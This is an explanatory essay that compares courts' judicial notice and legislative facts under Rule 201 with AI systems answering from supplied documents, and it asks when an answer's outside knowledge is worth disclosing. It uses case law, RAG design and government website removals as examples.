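# Judicial notice and AI answers from documents: when should outside knowledge be disclosed?

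## Courts and AI systems that must answer from a given record

Courts normally decide a case on its record, meaning the evidence and filings formally before them, and legal rules limit what a judge may add from elsewhere. Judicial notice is an exception in which a court accepts a fact as established although nobody has offered evidence for it. AI systems that answer questions from documents raise a similar problem, because they can also draw on what they learned in training, and readers may want to know when an answer does so.

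A judge is hearing a case about a car crash without a jury, and one driver may have been going the wrong way. No witness or exhibit establishes that the street is one-way, but the judge lives nearby and knows it is. Bellin and Ferguson's *Trial by Google* (2014), an article on judicial notice in the internet age, uses a one-way street as an example of a question that a court can now settle with a single search, by pulling up a picture of the road signs. The judge is probably right, but the city may have changed the street's direction after the crash, and one of the drivers would have pointed this out if anyone had raised the subject.

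Suppose a company finds a defect in a machine it bought, uploads the purchase contract to an AI system, and asks how long it has to sue the seller. The contract does not mention a deadline, but the system answers that the company has four years. That is the correct period for a sale of goods in New York, according to the New York State Senate's *Statute of Limitations in Contracts for Sale*. The four years run from the breach, even if the buyer does not know about it, and a breach of warranty normally happens on delivery. So a company that took delivery in March 2023 and discovered the defect in 2026 has until March 2027, not 2030. The parties may also have agreed to a shorter period, as little as one year, when they made the contract, perhaps in an annex that nobody uploaded. Or the law of another place may govern the contract.

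The added fact is useful in both cases and may well be true, but people can challenge it only if they know it was added. A company that thinks the four years came from its contract has no reason to ask which state's law applies.

### What a court has in front of it

This section uses the United States federal courts as an example because they publish plain descriptions of their work. A party is a person or organisation on one side of a case. In a civil lawsuit, the plaintiff brings the claim and the defendant answers it. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Understanding The Federal Courts*, the parties and their lawyers collect and present the evidence, normally without the court's help. The theory is that a contest between opponents gives the judge or jury the best chance of finding the truth. In some other legal systems, judges or court officials gather some of the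 evidence. Before the trial, each side must give the other information about the case, including witnesses' names and copies of relevant documents.

The fact-finder then decides whose version of events to believe. In a jury trial, the jury does this, while the judge decides which evidence the jurors may hear and explains the law to them. In a trial without a jury, the judge does all of it, which is why the judge in the car crash case can slip in a fact about the street.

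Courts try to keep fact-finders from relying on facts they learned outside court. Federal judges may not hear a case if they have personal knowledge of the disputed facts, and a judge will typically excuse a potential juror who already has information about the case. A judge who saw a car crash, for example, would have to step aside from a case about it. Knowing which way traffic runs on a local street is a much less obvious problem, and courts could not find judges and jurors who know nothing about the town.

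The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines the record as the official documented account of the proceedings, including all the pleadings (the parties' written statements of what they assert), evidence and exhibits. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives a more exact list for appeals in *FRAP 10. The Record On Appeal*: the original papers and exhibits that the parties filed in the trial court, the transcript if there is one, and a certified copy of the entries in the docket, the court's log of the case. The transcript is a word-for-word account of what people said, including the lawyers' objections, which the court reporter takes down so that a higher court can review them later.

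In an appeal, the losing party asks a higher court to review the decision. The court of appeals hears no witnesses, takes no new evidence and decides solely on the record from below, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. The party that appeals has to show a legal error that affected the decision. The appeal judges may also review the trial court's findings of fact, but they can generally overturn a decision on that ground only if the findings were "clearly erroneous". The Tenth Circuit's *Record on Appeal*, a page for people without lawyers, therefore advises them to present every argument and all their evidence to the trial court, because the appeal court generally will not consider anything new. For most litigants the appeal is the last stage, since the federal courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year and the Supreme Court hears oral argument in fewer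 than 100.

In the one-way street example, suppose the judge rules against the driver and writes only that the driver "was travelling in the wrong direction". The appeal judges find nothing in the record about the direction of the street, so they cannot tell whether the trial judge misremembered a witness, inferred the direction from the angle of a parked car in a photograph, or already knew it. If the judge instead announces during the trial that the street is one-way northbound and that the court will treat this as established, the driver's lawyer can reply that the city only made the street one-way in June, and the crash was in May. Both the announcement and the reply are then in the transcript, so the appeal court can read them even if the trial judge ignores the reply.

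That second course is roughly what a court does when it takes judicial notice properly, and federal courts do so only for facts that are not open to reasonable dispute.

### How a language model answers from documents

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters. Training adjusts these parameters over an enormous body of text to improve the model's predictions.

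A model picks up many facts during training, although it has no list of them that anyone could consult. It can complete "the capital of France is" because its parameters make "Paris" the likely next word. A model's parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what it can state from training alone. Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues (2025), in *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures*, note that this memory leaves out whatever happened after training and can be thin in specialised fields.

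Supplied documents are the texts that a user or a search component gives a model to answer from. Mechanically there is not much to it. The software places the documents and the question together in the model's input, usually with an instruction to rely on the documents, and the model continues the text as it always does. Each new word then depends on

*the documents, the question, the answer so far, and the parameters.*

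Changing the documents can change the answer, but the model uses its parameters to produce every word, because it could not read the documents without them. An instruction to use only the contract is more text in the input. It makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, but it does not cut off the knowledge stored in the parameters.

Often nobody picks out the documents by hand, because there are thousands of them. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a design in which a system first finds relevant passages and then has a model answer with them in view. Lewis and colleagues introduced it, according to *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (2026), as a way to combine what a model can generate from its parameters with material from an outside store. If the company with the defective machine had such a system for all its contracts,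 it might work like this:

1. Before anyone asks anything, the software cuts the contracts into passages and builds a searchable index of them.
2. The company asks how long it has to sue. The retrieval component uses the question as a search query and ranks the passages by how well they match it.
3. The software puts the best few passages into the model's input, together with the question. Perhaps these are the warranty clause and some clauses about delivery and payment.
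4. The model writes its answer.

The third step matters for the comparison with courts because a court's record is at least the same for everyone who looks at it, while a RAG user may not know what the record was. Suppose an annex does cut the period for suing to one year, but the search ranks that passage sixth and the software passes on only five. The company believes the system has answered from its files, but the model never received the decisive page, and its answer of "four years" is both wrong and added from memory.

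Many systems also attach citations to their answers, though they do so at different stages. In *MegaMem* (2026), a design for searching very large collections, the model first writes its answer from the retrieved passages. A separate component then compares the finished answer with the documents to identify which ones support its claims. Researchers have tested how reliably citations in general show where an answer came from.

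The words "four years" in an answer look the same whether a clause in the contract made them likely or the model's parameters would have done so anyway. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains that this problem is worst for documents that overlap with a model's training data, because the model can either read the fact or recall it and produce the same words. A well-known statute is likely to overlap with the training data, but a private contract usually isn't. If a private contract contains an unusual term, such as a deadline of fourteen months, an answer that repeats the term very probably came from the page. The wording therefore gives readers a clue to the source only when the document and the model's memory disagree, which is hopefully uncommon.

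### Support and use

Whether a document supports a claim is easily confused with whether a model used the document to produce it. A document supports a claim if the document, read fairly, establishes the claim. A model uses a document if the document influenced how the model produced the claim. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) notes that a passage can agree with a claim "it did not produce". *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" when given a document that names Paris, and still answers "Paris" when given a document about the capital of Canada instead. Only the first document supports the answer, and the model may not have used it, since it evidently could have answered without it.

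Conversely, a document can shape an answer without supporting it. For example, a contract might give the buyer four weeks to report a defect, and the system might answer that the buyer has four weeks to sue.

Anyone who has the document and the answer can check support by reading them. Use is a question of cause and effect inside a computation, and reading will not settle it. Commercial products do not always keep the two apart. A grounded answer is one that a system presents as resting on the supplied documents, and Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, a help page for its document assistant, promises that chat responses "only use data from your sources". Taken literally this is a promise about use. What the user gets for checking it is a set of citations that lead to quoted passages, and these can only show support. (The promise also depends on where the user opens the chat. Under Google's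 *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*, chats with a notebook in the Gemini app can include web searches.)

Appeal judges are in a similar position. They can check the record for evidence that a street is one-way, but they cannot observe the trial judge's thinking to see whether that evidence made the difference.

### A rule for outside claims

The four-year deadline is an outside claim because it matters to the answer and the supplied documents do not support it. One policy would forbid such claims. Ishihara and colleagues propose something close to this for a system that would help Japanese courts with medical cases. Japanese civil judges decide solely on the claims and evidence the parties submit. Under the proposal, an answer counts as inappropriate if its information comes from the model's training.

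That may be the right standard for a court, but it would be a poor one for the company with the defective machine, because the deadline is probably the most valuable part of the answer. Under a less strict disclosure rule, the system could give the deadline as long as it also told the company that the contract does not contain it. The company could then check the law or look for a missing annex.

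Such a rule may be hard to apply. The system would have to recognise which of its claims come from outside the document and judge which of those matter enough to disclose. Understanding any document takes some outside knowledge, and readers would not want a notice that the meaning of "delivery" came from elsewhere. In court, the opposing party also has a strong reason to challenge an unproved fact, whereas someone who asks an AI system about a contract usually has nobody else checking the answer.

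Whether anyone could test that a system obeys the disclosure rule depends a good deal on the rule's wording. If the system must flag whatever the documents do not support, a checker can compare the answer with the documents claim by claim. Checking a rule to flag whatever came from memory requires evidence about how the model produced the answer.

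## Which facts a judge may accept without proof

Rule 201 of the *Rules of Evidence*, which Congress adopted in 1975, sets the standard for judicial notice in federal courts. The rule covers an "adjudicative fact only", and the fact must be "not subject to reasonable dispute". A fact meets that standard if it "is generally known within the trial court's territorial jurisdiction", or if the court can establish it easily and exactly from "sources whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned".

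The standard has not changed since, although the drafters made minor changes to the wording in 2011. *Why Trial Lawyers Should Take Greater Notice of Rule 201* (Notter, 2025) lists census data, court records, corporate earnings, maps and product labels among the facts the rule covers. Most states have a similar rule. Minnesota's version, *Rule 201. Judicial Notice of Adjudicative Facts* (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes), allows notice on the same two grounds, but only in civil cases, because its drafters thought the law on criminal cases was too unsettled to put into a rule.

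An adjudicative fact is a fact about the parties and events of a particular case, such as which way traffic ran on a certain street on the day of a crash. Kenneth Culp Davis, the law professor who coined the term in 1942, described these facts as "who did what, where, when, how, and with what motive or intent". Rule 201 does not cover legislative facts, which are the general facts a court relies on when deciding what the law is or should be. It also does not cover the background knowledge that people need to follow any evidence.

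### General knowledge, reliable sources and a judge who is sure

*Challenging Judicial Notice of Facts on the Internet* (Barger, 2013) cites a federal appeals court for the view that "generally known" facts are those in the "unaided memory of the populace". A fact that people would have to look up is not generally known, however quickly they could find it, and the court needs a reliable source for it instead.

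Whether a fact is generally known also depends on where the court sits. In 1919 a California court took notice that a stretch of Mission Street in San Francisco was a business district, since probably everyone in the courtroom knew it. Edmund Morgan, an evidence scholar, later pointed out that a court in an eastern state could not have done so.

A judge may accept a fact that nobody in the courtroom knew beforehand if a reliable source establishes it. Bellin and Ferguson describe an employment case in which the plaintiff had ninety days to sue after receiving an official letter. The judge typed the letter's tracking number into the Postal Service's website, found the delivery date, and ruled that the suit was too late. Some facts are both widely known and verifiable in a reliable source. Barger describes a woman who claimed royalties for songs she said she had recorded with Elvis Presley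 in 1999. The magistrate judge cited websites that gave Presley's date of death as August 16, 1977, mentioned the recent celebration of the thirtieth anniversary, and dismissed the claim as frivolous.

The judge in the car crash case is sure that the street is one-way, but that certainty doesn't satisfy either part of the rule. To take notice of the direction, the judge would have to conclude that people in the district generally know it, which is unlikely for a side street, or find a source such as the city's traffic orders. Once the court has the traffic order, it doesn't need the judge's memory. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, said in 1910 that judges should disregard information from sources "personal and private" to their own experience.

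One reason is that people are bad at distinguishing what everybody knows from what they happen to know themselves. Morgan warned in 1944 that a judge may generalise from a small segment of human experience and think the result beyond question, or may mistake a half-truth for the whole truth. He added that these errors may never appear in the record, where a higher court could correct them. He also thought that a high probability that a fact is true might justify making the other side produce evidence, but not dispensing with evidence altogether.

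Judges do not always keep to this. In a 2010 case that Bellin and Ferguson cite, a federal judge in New Mexico took notice that a road was well travelled, relying on personal experience of the area and a Google Maps search for the exact address. The map could show where the address was, but the judge's knowledge of the traffic seems to have come from memory. In an older case, an appeals court wrongly reversed a trial judge for refusing to notice that a particular streetcar had a gong. Streetcars generally had gongs, but a 1946 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* observed that it does not follow that this one had a gong at the time.

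### Davis and the committee

The advisory committee that drafted Rule 201 borrowed much of its reasoning from Davis but rejected his conclusion. Both started from the premise that the best way to settle a dispute about the facts of a case is to take evidence and let the other side attack it through cross-examination, rebuttal evidence and argument.

The committee concluded that courts should dispense with ordinary proof "only in clear cases", when there is nothing to settle. It called a "high degree of indisputability" the essential prerequisite and saw no reason to depart from judges' tradition of caution.

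Davis wrote in 1964 that "the key to a fair trial is opportunity to use the appropriate weapons", meaning rebuttal, cross-examination and argument. On this view, a judge can accept a fact that somebody might conceivably dispute, as long as the parties get a real chance to dispute it. The committee summarised his conclusion as being that courts should take judicial notice whenever it is convenient, so long as the procedure is fair to the parties.

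Suppose the buyer of a defective machine wants to show that such machines normally last about ten years, and the only source is a trade magazine. A reasonable person could question the magazine, so under the committee's rule the buyer has to find a witness. Under Davis's approach, the judge could announce an intention to accept ten years and ask whether anyone objects. If the seller thinks the figure is six, the seller can say so and bring evidence. If the seller doesn't object, the court doesn't have to spend time hearing a witness.

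The committee's approach requires parties to prove many things that nobody seriously doubts. James Bradley Thayer, a nineteenth-century evidence scholar whom Davis quoted with approval, complained that judges' failure to use judicial notice "tends daily to smother trials with technicality". The burden also falls unevenly. According to the abstract of *Evidence Without Judicial Notice*, prosecutors can easily call police officers and laboratory staff, who testify as part of their job, while criminal defendants often have little practical ability to summon anyone.

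The strict standard does not guarantee truth either, because it measures agreement. In 1855 the Supreme Court of Indiana declared, as a matter of general knowledge, that drinking beer was not necessarily more harmful than lemonade or ice cream. In 1928 a New York court took judicial notice that X-rays in the hands of specialists involved "little or no danger". Onstott argues that a scientific principle acquires "a false sense of truth" when courts repeatedly notice it, and later courts may then be slow to abandon it.

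Davis's approach instead puts the burden on whoever objects. A party without money or a good lawyer may let a doubtful fact pass, and the court will treat that silence as agreement. The approach also fails completely if the judge does not announce the fact. The committee wrote of a "frequent failure to recognize judicial notice as such", and judges who do not realise they have supplied a fact will not invite anyone to reply to it.

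I think much of the disagreement comes down to what happens after a court takes notice.

In a civil trial under Rule 201, the jury must accept a noticed fact as conclusive, so Barger, quoting another appeals court, compares notice to directing a verdict on that fact. Thayer and Wigmore wanted judges to use notice more freely, but they held that the other side could still contest the fact afterwards. Morgan wanted noticed facts to be final and therefore few. Either combination is coherent, but a loose standard would be hard to defend when notice is final, because the parties could not contest doubtful facts once the court had accepted them.

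The disclosure rule for AI answers is closer to Davis's approach, because it requires a chance to check an outside claim but doesn't require proof that the claim is beyond dispute. It also has the same weakness, since nobody can challenge an addition that isn't disclosed.

### Testing a website

When the committee wrote the rule, a reliable source meant a printed almanac, map or encyclopedia. The internet has made far more facts easy to look up. A party who offers a web page as ordinary evidence has to show that it is genuine and overcome the rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove what they assert. Judicial notice is attractive because it avoids both problems. A judge can also err by refusing to take notice. In 2007 the Tenth Circuit reversed a trial court for failing to take notice of earnings figures on the website of Northrop Grumman, a defence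 company.

Bellin and Ferguson found that courts were making these decisions with little explanation, and they proposed three things to check about a source:

- **Knowledge.** Do the people behind the source have expertise in the subject?
- **Independence.** Do they have a bias that is relevant to the fact in question?
- **Motive for accuracy.** Do they lose something, such as readers or revenue, if they get it wrong?

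The court should then ask whether anyone can give a real, not fanciful, reason to doubt the source. If so, it must refuse to take judicial notice. It can also consider other factors, such as past errors or whether independent sources agree.

A source's bias matters only if it favours the party who wants the fact noticed. Critics say that the New York City police have an incentive to make crime look rarer than it is. That would be a good reason to reject the department's statistics when a prosecutor offers them to show that a neighbourhood is safe, but a defence lawyer could still use them to show that crime there is common.

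Google Maps is the easiest of the article's examples. A prosecutor has proved where a drug sale took place and wants the court to take judicial notice that the spot is next to a school, which can increase the sentence. Google draws on official maps and sends out cars to check the roads, has no stake in where the school is, and would lose users if its maps were often wrong. Bellin and Ferguson would therefore allow notice unless the defence can point to a specific problem.

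They would also allow it for WebMD, a medical website, in a case about an employee who says she was fired because of migraines.

The fact here is that migraines can cause sensitivity to light. A named doctor has reviewed the page, the site has no obvious reason to slant it, and many other sources list the same symptom. But the motive for accuracy seems weaker than Bellin and Ferguson suggest. Drivers will complain if a map misdirects them, but a reader with a headache may never find out that a medical page was wrong, so the main reason to accept the fact is probably that independent sources agree on it. Accepting it without proof is also in some tension with the rest of evidence law. Segal's *Clashing Standards in the Courtroom* contrasts how easily judges can take notice of a scientific fact with the high bar that scientific experts must clear before they may testify.

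Zillow, a property website, fails the test as a source for what a house was worth. It calculates its estimates with a secret formula from public records and data that users submit. Zillow may know a lot about calculating, but it does not check the number of bedrooms, and a homeowner who supplies that number has a reason to exaggerate. The estimate could still be accurate, but the court has no way to assess the people whose information went into it.

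For the same reason, courts have mostly refused to take notice of facts from Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. A scholar who reviewed hundreds of cases mentioning Wikipedia found only two in which a court took notice of a fact from it. In one, the court took notice that urea is an acid with a very low pH, but urea is not an acid in any ordinary sense, and its solution in water is roughly neutral.

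### Choosing a fact the source can establish

In the last example, a witness says that a fast food restaurant sells a certain item, and a party wants to support this with the menu on the restaurant's website. The company knows what it sells, but it may exaggerate its range or neglect to update the page, and there are few independent sources to check the menu against. Bellin and Ferguson suggest that the court notice only what the online menu contains, not that the restaurant sells the item, and let the jury see a printout.

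This change makes the fact practically indisputable, because anyone can read the menu. But the jury still has to infer from the menu what the restaurant sold, and the other side's lawyer can dispute that inference. In a case against Toyota that Barger cites, the Tenth Circuit similarly took notice that a government agency's files contained documents about a vehicle defect, but not that the documents were true.

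Courts were adjusting facts in this way long before the internet. They would accept without proof that the Ohio was a navigable river, but not the exact point where it stopped being navigable. Similarly, a court could take notice that Zillow displayed a certain estimate on a certain day. A narrower fact like this is easier to accept partly because it proves less, and it may be useless to a party who has to prove what the house was worth.

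Timing is a common reason that an accurate source leads a court to the wrong result. A photograph of a road sign can establish that a street was one-way on the day of the photograph. If the city changed the street's direction between the crash and that day, a court that relies on the photograph will get the case wrong.

### When government pages change

Courts have generally regarded government websites as among the safest sources, and have often taken notice of them with hardly any discussion. Facts noticed this way could decide a case. One federal court dismissed a claim against Wells Fargo because the bank was on an official list of national banks, and the relevant statute did not apply to national banks. Another used a National Institutes of Health publication on the symptoms of an unusual disorder to work out when a plaintiff could have known about a claim. The First Circuit, a federal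 appeals court, took a description of Lyme disease from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) website.

Gryskiewicz (2026), in *Trump Admin's Agency Records Purge Tests Judicial Notice*, warns that changes to government reports and websites under the Trump administration may cast doubt on this practice. The removals began early in 2025. *Order Granting TRO* (2025), a temporary order in a lawsuit by the group Doctors for America, describes a government memorandum that gave agencies until January 31 to take down material promoting "gender ideology". The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration removed numerous pages and datasets in response. According to Wikipedia's *2025 United States government online resource removals* (2026), the CDC altered or removed over 3,000 pages and the Census Bureau removed about 3,000 pages of research materials, though agencies later restored some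 of the content. (A court would be unlikely to take notice of those figures, given where they come from.)

Federal agencies have continued removing web pages in 2026. Yoder (2026) reported in July, in *Energy Department removes more than 1,600 webpages from public website*, that the department took down the pages without explaining why. EDGI's *EPA’s Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark* (2026) shows that the Environmental Protection Agency took down its climate research homepage between September 8 and September 10.

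An altered web page is more dangerous than a missing one because it still looks like an official source. Until November 2025, the CDC's website said that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, which is what the research shows. The CDC then replaced this with a statement that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", as CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reported. A paediatrician who chairs the American Academy of Pediatrics' infectious disease committee told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he did not know whether people could still trust information from the CDC. A court that treated the agency as beyond question could have told one jury to accept the old statement and a later jury to accept the new one, although the science had not changed.

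Bellin and Ferguson's test handles this better than a general trust in government websites, because judges apply it to the particular fact. The CDC still has expertise, but on vaccines and autism an opponent can now give a concrete reason to question its independence. Nobody has a comparable reason to doubt the Postal Service's delivery date for a letter, and refusing to accept such facts would be an overreaction. The hard cases are probably in between, such as a health statistic from an agency that has altered other pages but is not known to have altered that one.

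A court can notice that the CDC published a certain statement on a certain date without endorsing the statement, but the court needs a reliable copy. Bellin and Ferguson recommend that courts put a printout in the record with the date and time of viewing. Web pages disappeared for ordinary reasons even before 2025. Bellin and Ferguson cite a study that found that 29% of the links in Supreme Court opinions from 1996 to 2010 no longer worked.

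Older versions of government web pages are becoming harder to get from the government itself. The Environmental Protection Agency plans to retire its web archive on December 31, 2026, according to Jacobs's *EPA quietly “decommissioning” its web archive* (2026). Private copies can fill some of the gaps. Techdirt's *NFP Restores All The Content From Climate.gov That Trump Attempted To Disappear* (2026) describes how a nonprofit restored the content of a federal climate website. A court that wanted to rely on such a copy would need some assurance that it matched the original, so it would have to ask about the nonprofit as well as the agency.

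## Knowledge judges use without announcing it

Rule 201 does not cover legislative facts or background knowledge, so judges can use both without announcing it, and neither has to be beyond reasonable dispute.

### Facts behind the law

Suppose a court has to decide whether sellers of used machines should be liable for hidden defects. It would help to know whether buyers can usually find such defects by inspecting the machine. This is a legislative fact, and probably nobody could establish it beyond dispute. But the court has to adopt some rule, and a judge who refused to think about inspections would still be relying on an unstated view of them.

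Davis therefore argued that judge-made law "would stop growing" if judges could consider only indisputable facts, because the facts they most need for hard questions of law are usually open to dispute. The committee agreed, and its notes to the *Rules of Evidence* adopt Morgan's description. Morgan was strict about noticing the facts of a particular case, but he held that a judge working out the law may search for information independently and reject what both sides say. The parties can discuss such facts in their briefs (written arguments), but the judge owes them no further warning. A court may still choose to take evidence, as in 1934, when the Supreme Court sent back a case about milk regulation in New York so that the trial court could hear evidence about the milk trade.

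The committee's main example was the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hawkins v. United States* (1958). Prosecutors had accused Hawkins of taking a girl from Arkansas to Oklahoma for prostitution, and called his wife as a witness over his objection. An old rule let defendants block a spouse's testimony against them. The government wanted to let the witness decide, but the Court kept the rule. Justice Black wrote that such testimony would "be likely to destroy almost any marriage".

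Whether the Hawkinses' own marriage would survive is a question about the parties. Black's claim was about marriages in general, and the Court used it to choose a rule for everyone, which makes it a legislative fact. No witness had testified about it, and it is hardly indisputable. Davis thought it would be "obviously intolerable" to bar the Court from considering it. (Not everyone draws the line in the same place. Proctor (2024), in *Rethinking Legislative Facts*, observes that few people agree on what legislative facts are, who should find them, or how.)

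Justice Stewart agreed with the result but thought the Court's assumptions were "perhaps naive". The Hawkinses were living apart, and the husband had called his wife his "ex-wife" in his testimony. Stewart wanted to know what had happened in the roughly nineteen states that had dropped or changed the rule. He also suggested asking trial judges and practising lawyers, since a single lawsuit could never produce all the information the Court needed.

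The U.S. Supreme Court changed its mind 22 years later, in *Trammel v. United States* (1980). Chief Justice Burger wrote that when one spouse is willing to testify against the other, the relationship "is almost certainly in disrepair", so there is little left to protect. Since then, the witness has decided whether to testify. But Elizabeth Trammel had testified about her husband's heroin dealing in return for immunity and lenient treatment, so she may have done it more to avoid prison than because her marriage was failing. Burger also noted that the number of states letting defendants block such testimony had fallen from 31 to 24, which is evidence of what lawmakers had come to think but only indirect evidence of what happens to couples. Justice Stewart, who had also been on the Court in 1958, remarked that it was now accepting the same arguments it had rejected then.

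Both assumptions about marriage sound reasonable, and the Court offered no figures on what became of couples after one of them testified.

### When the general fact is wrong

Black was making a prediction, and predictions are especially hard to check. Dyk (2023), in *The Role of Non-Adjudicative Facts in Judicial Decisionmaking*, distinguishes them from claims about the past or present, which people can at least compare with records. Dyk, a federal appeals judge, defends the use of legislative facts but thinks courts should look for relevant experience before making predictions. In one case, a state warned that a new remedy for defendants with bad lawyers would flood the courts with claims. The Supreme Court replied that courts had recognised such claims for over thirty years without being overwhelmed. It did less well in 1997, when it predicted that a private lawsuit against President Clinton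 was unlikely to take much of his time.

Lawyers can supply facts in their briefs. In 1908 Louis Brandeis filed a 113-page brief with extracts from more than ninety reports on the effects of long working hours on women, which the other side could read and answer. Judges now often cite sources they found on their own, and nobody can answer a source that first appears in the decision. *Confronting Supreme Court Fact Finding* (Larsen, 2012) examined 120 of the most prominent Supreme Court cases from 2000 to 2010. In 56% of them, at least one justice supported a legislative fact with a source that was in none of the briefs. In a 2011 case about violent video games, Justice Thomas cited 59 sources on how the founding generation saw parental authority, and 57 of them came from the Court's own research.

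Larsen argues that when judges use outside knowledge without announcing it, they deny the parties the chance to object. She also argues that the parties cannot prevent this by preparing better, because they would have to anticipate everything a judge might find on the internet.

Letting the parties reply would not catch every mistake, though. In 2002 Justice Kennedy wrote that the reoffending rate of untreated sex offenders had been estimated to be "as high as 80%". Ellman and Ellman (2015), in *Frightening and High*, traced the figure back through its sources. Kennedy cited a 1988 Justice Department guide, which relied on a 1986 article in *Psychology Today*, a popular magazine. The article gave no source for the figure. It was co-written by a counsellor who ran a treatment programme in an Oregon prison, and he was contrasting untreated offenders with those who completed his programme.

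Kennedy probably found the guide in the government's brief, so the prisoner's lawyers could have looked it up too. A year later the Court repeated his description of the risk as "frightening and high", and Ellman and Ellman found the phrase in 91 judicial opinions. When the Iowa Supreme Court upheld limits on where offenders could live, it said that "numerous authorities" had acknowledged the risk, but it cited only the Supreme Court. Studies put the true rate at a small fraction of 80%, according to ProPublica's *Supreme Court Errors Are Not Hard to Find*.

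ProPublica, a news organisation, also checked 83 randomly chosen majority opinions from 2011 to 2015. Only 24 contained legislative facts, and the reporters found seven errors in them. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but some of the errors were serious. In a case about background checks on NASA contractors, Justice Alito wrote that 88% of private companies carry out such checks. The number came from a brief by a trade association for companies that sell background checks, and the association could not tell ProPublica its source.

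AI answers can also contain general facts of this sort. If a system reads a contract and advises the buyer not to sue, because most such disputes settle, it is relying on a claim about disputes in general. The buyer would want to know that the claim isn't in the contract and where it came from, since the "80%" figure looked credible for years to people who never checked the citation.

### What everyone understands by "car"

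Background knowledge is a different problem because nobody could disclose all of it. Thayer wrote in 1898 that in judicial reasoning, as in any other, "not a step can be taken without assuming something which has not been proved".

Davis estimated that every case involves hundreds or thousands of facts that nobody proves. The committee borrowed his example of a witness to an accident who mentions a "car". Everyone in the courtroom takes this to mean an automobile, not a railway carriage, and understands that it moves under its own power and probably has four wheels with rubber tyres. The parties could not introduce evidence of all this, and a judge who tried to announce it would need more words, which listeners would also have to understand from experience.

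The committee's list also includes an internal combustion engine. That was a safe assumption when the committee wrote it, but a car today might be electric, so a judge who assumed that a pedestrian must have heard the engine could easily be wrong. The assumption does no harm in a dispute about who owned the car, but a party should be able to contest it when the dispute is about whether the pedestrian had any warning.

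So what the court does with a fact matters, as well as whether the fact is common knowledge. The committee tried to show this with two pairs of cases.

In the earlier Illinois case, *The People v. Strook* (1932), the prosecution had to prove that a burglary took place in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Its evidence was that the victim lived at 7956 South Chicago Avenue. The court refused to take judicial notice that this address was in Chicago, so the proof failed. In *People v. Pride* (1959), a witness testifying in Chicago gave an address on South Anthony Avenue, again without naming the city. The same court took notice that people commonly omit the city when they give local addresses, and it accepted the proof.

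In *Strook*, on the committee's reading, the prosecution was asking the court to add a fact about a place, whereas in *Pride* the court was working out what a witness meant. The difference is real but uncomfortably small. The missing link was the same in both cases, and the court could have described the *Strook* testimony as a local way of speaking too. The *Strook* prosecutors could also have used a city map, which would easily count as a reliable source under the modern rule.

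The other pair comes from North Carolina and concerns a state-published table of car stopping distances. In *Ennis v. Dupree* (1964), a car had hit a child who suddenly appeared in the road. The state's supreme court referred to the table in explaining why the driver could not have stopped in time, and it agreed that the trial judge had been right to end the case for lack of evidence. A year later, in *Hughes v. Vestal*, the court disapproved of a trial judge who had used judicial notice to put the same table into evidence. It said that its own earlier use of the table had only been "rhetorical and illustrative".

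The committee saw a "vast difference" between consulting such a table to assess testimony and telling a jury exactly how it applies. The distinction has some merit, because jurors may treat an official table as the answer. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 44 feet in a second, so a table that allows the driver one second to react will give a stopping distance 22 feet shorter than one that allows a second and a half. Road surface and brakes also affect the distance. But the plaintiff in *Ennis* had just as much reason to raise these points as the parties in *Hughes*. If the table influenced the decision at all, calling it an illustration made it harder to challenge without making it less important.

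### A dog in a hot car

The D.C. Court of Appeals' decision in *Ross v. United States* (2025) shows how hard the line is to draw, even when judges try to. On September 4, 2023, Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car in Washington with all four windows open three to five inches. The temperature outside reached 98 degrees Fahrenheit. A passer-by heard barking and called for help, and firefighters freed the dog. Ross came back after about an hour and twenty minutes, roughly 45 minutes after the rescue. A judge sitting without a jury convicted her of animal cruelty and said that nobody needs an expert to know what happens to a dog in a hot car.

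The trial judge properly took judicial notice of the outside temperature from a National Weather Service printout. But no one had measured the temperature inside the car, and the animal control officer testified that Cinnamon "looked fine" when he arrived. The government argued that common sense could supply the rest.

The appeal court ruled, by two votes to one, that the evidence was insufficient for any rational judge to find Ross guilty beyond a reasonable doubt. Judge Shanker, writing for the majority, accepted that people may use common sense to draw inferences from evidence, but held that it cannot replace evidence. In his view, an inference tends to become guesswork when it depends on assuming that there were no mitigating facts. In Ross's case, the shade of a tree and the open windows might have kept the car tolerable. The court took the same approach in an earlier case, *Long v.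 United States*, about a stolen ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid. The car ran and looked decent, but jurors could not infer that it was worth at least $1,000 when they knew nothing about its mileage or maintenance.

Judge Deahl, in dissent, thought this principle was too broad. Nobody had offered proof that a dog is an animal, because none was needed. If Ross had broken the dog's legs with a baseball bat, the prosecution would not have needed a witness to say this was harmful. Even in *Long*, the court had ordered a conviction for a lesser offence because the car was obviously worth something. Judges and jurors, he wrote, are not "tabula rasa bots" who know nothing beyond what they learned at trial. He thought the question was always whether the particular fact was obvious enough.

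Deahl seems to be right that this is a matter of degree. Every inference assumes that some unusual circumstance was absent, and the majority did not ask the government to prove that Ross had not left a bowl of ice in the car. Deahl also answered the testimony that Cinnamon looked fine by noting that the firefighters had freed her less than halfway through Ross's absence. There was also evidence beyond common sense, since the officer, who had dealt with over fifty dogs in cars, testified that a longer stay "could definitely have been fatal".

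The majority found this testimony too general because the officer had not inspected the car or said how hot it would have to get. The judges disagreed about whether the car was in the shade, although they had all seen the same police video.

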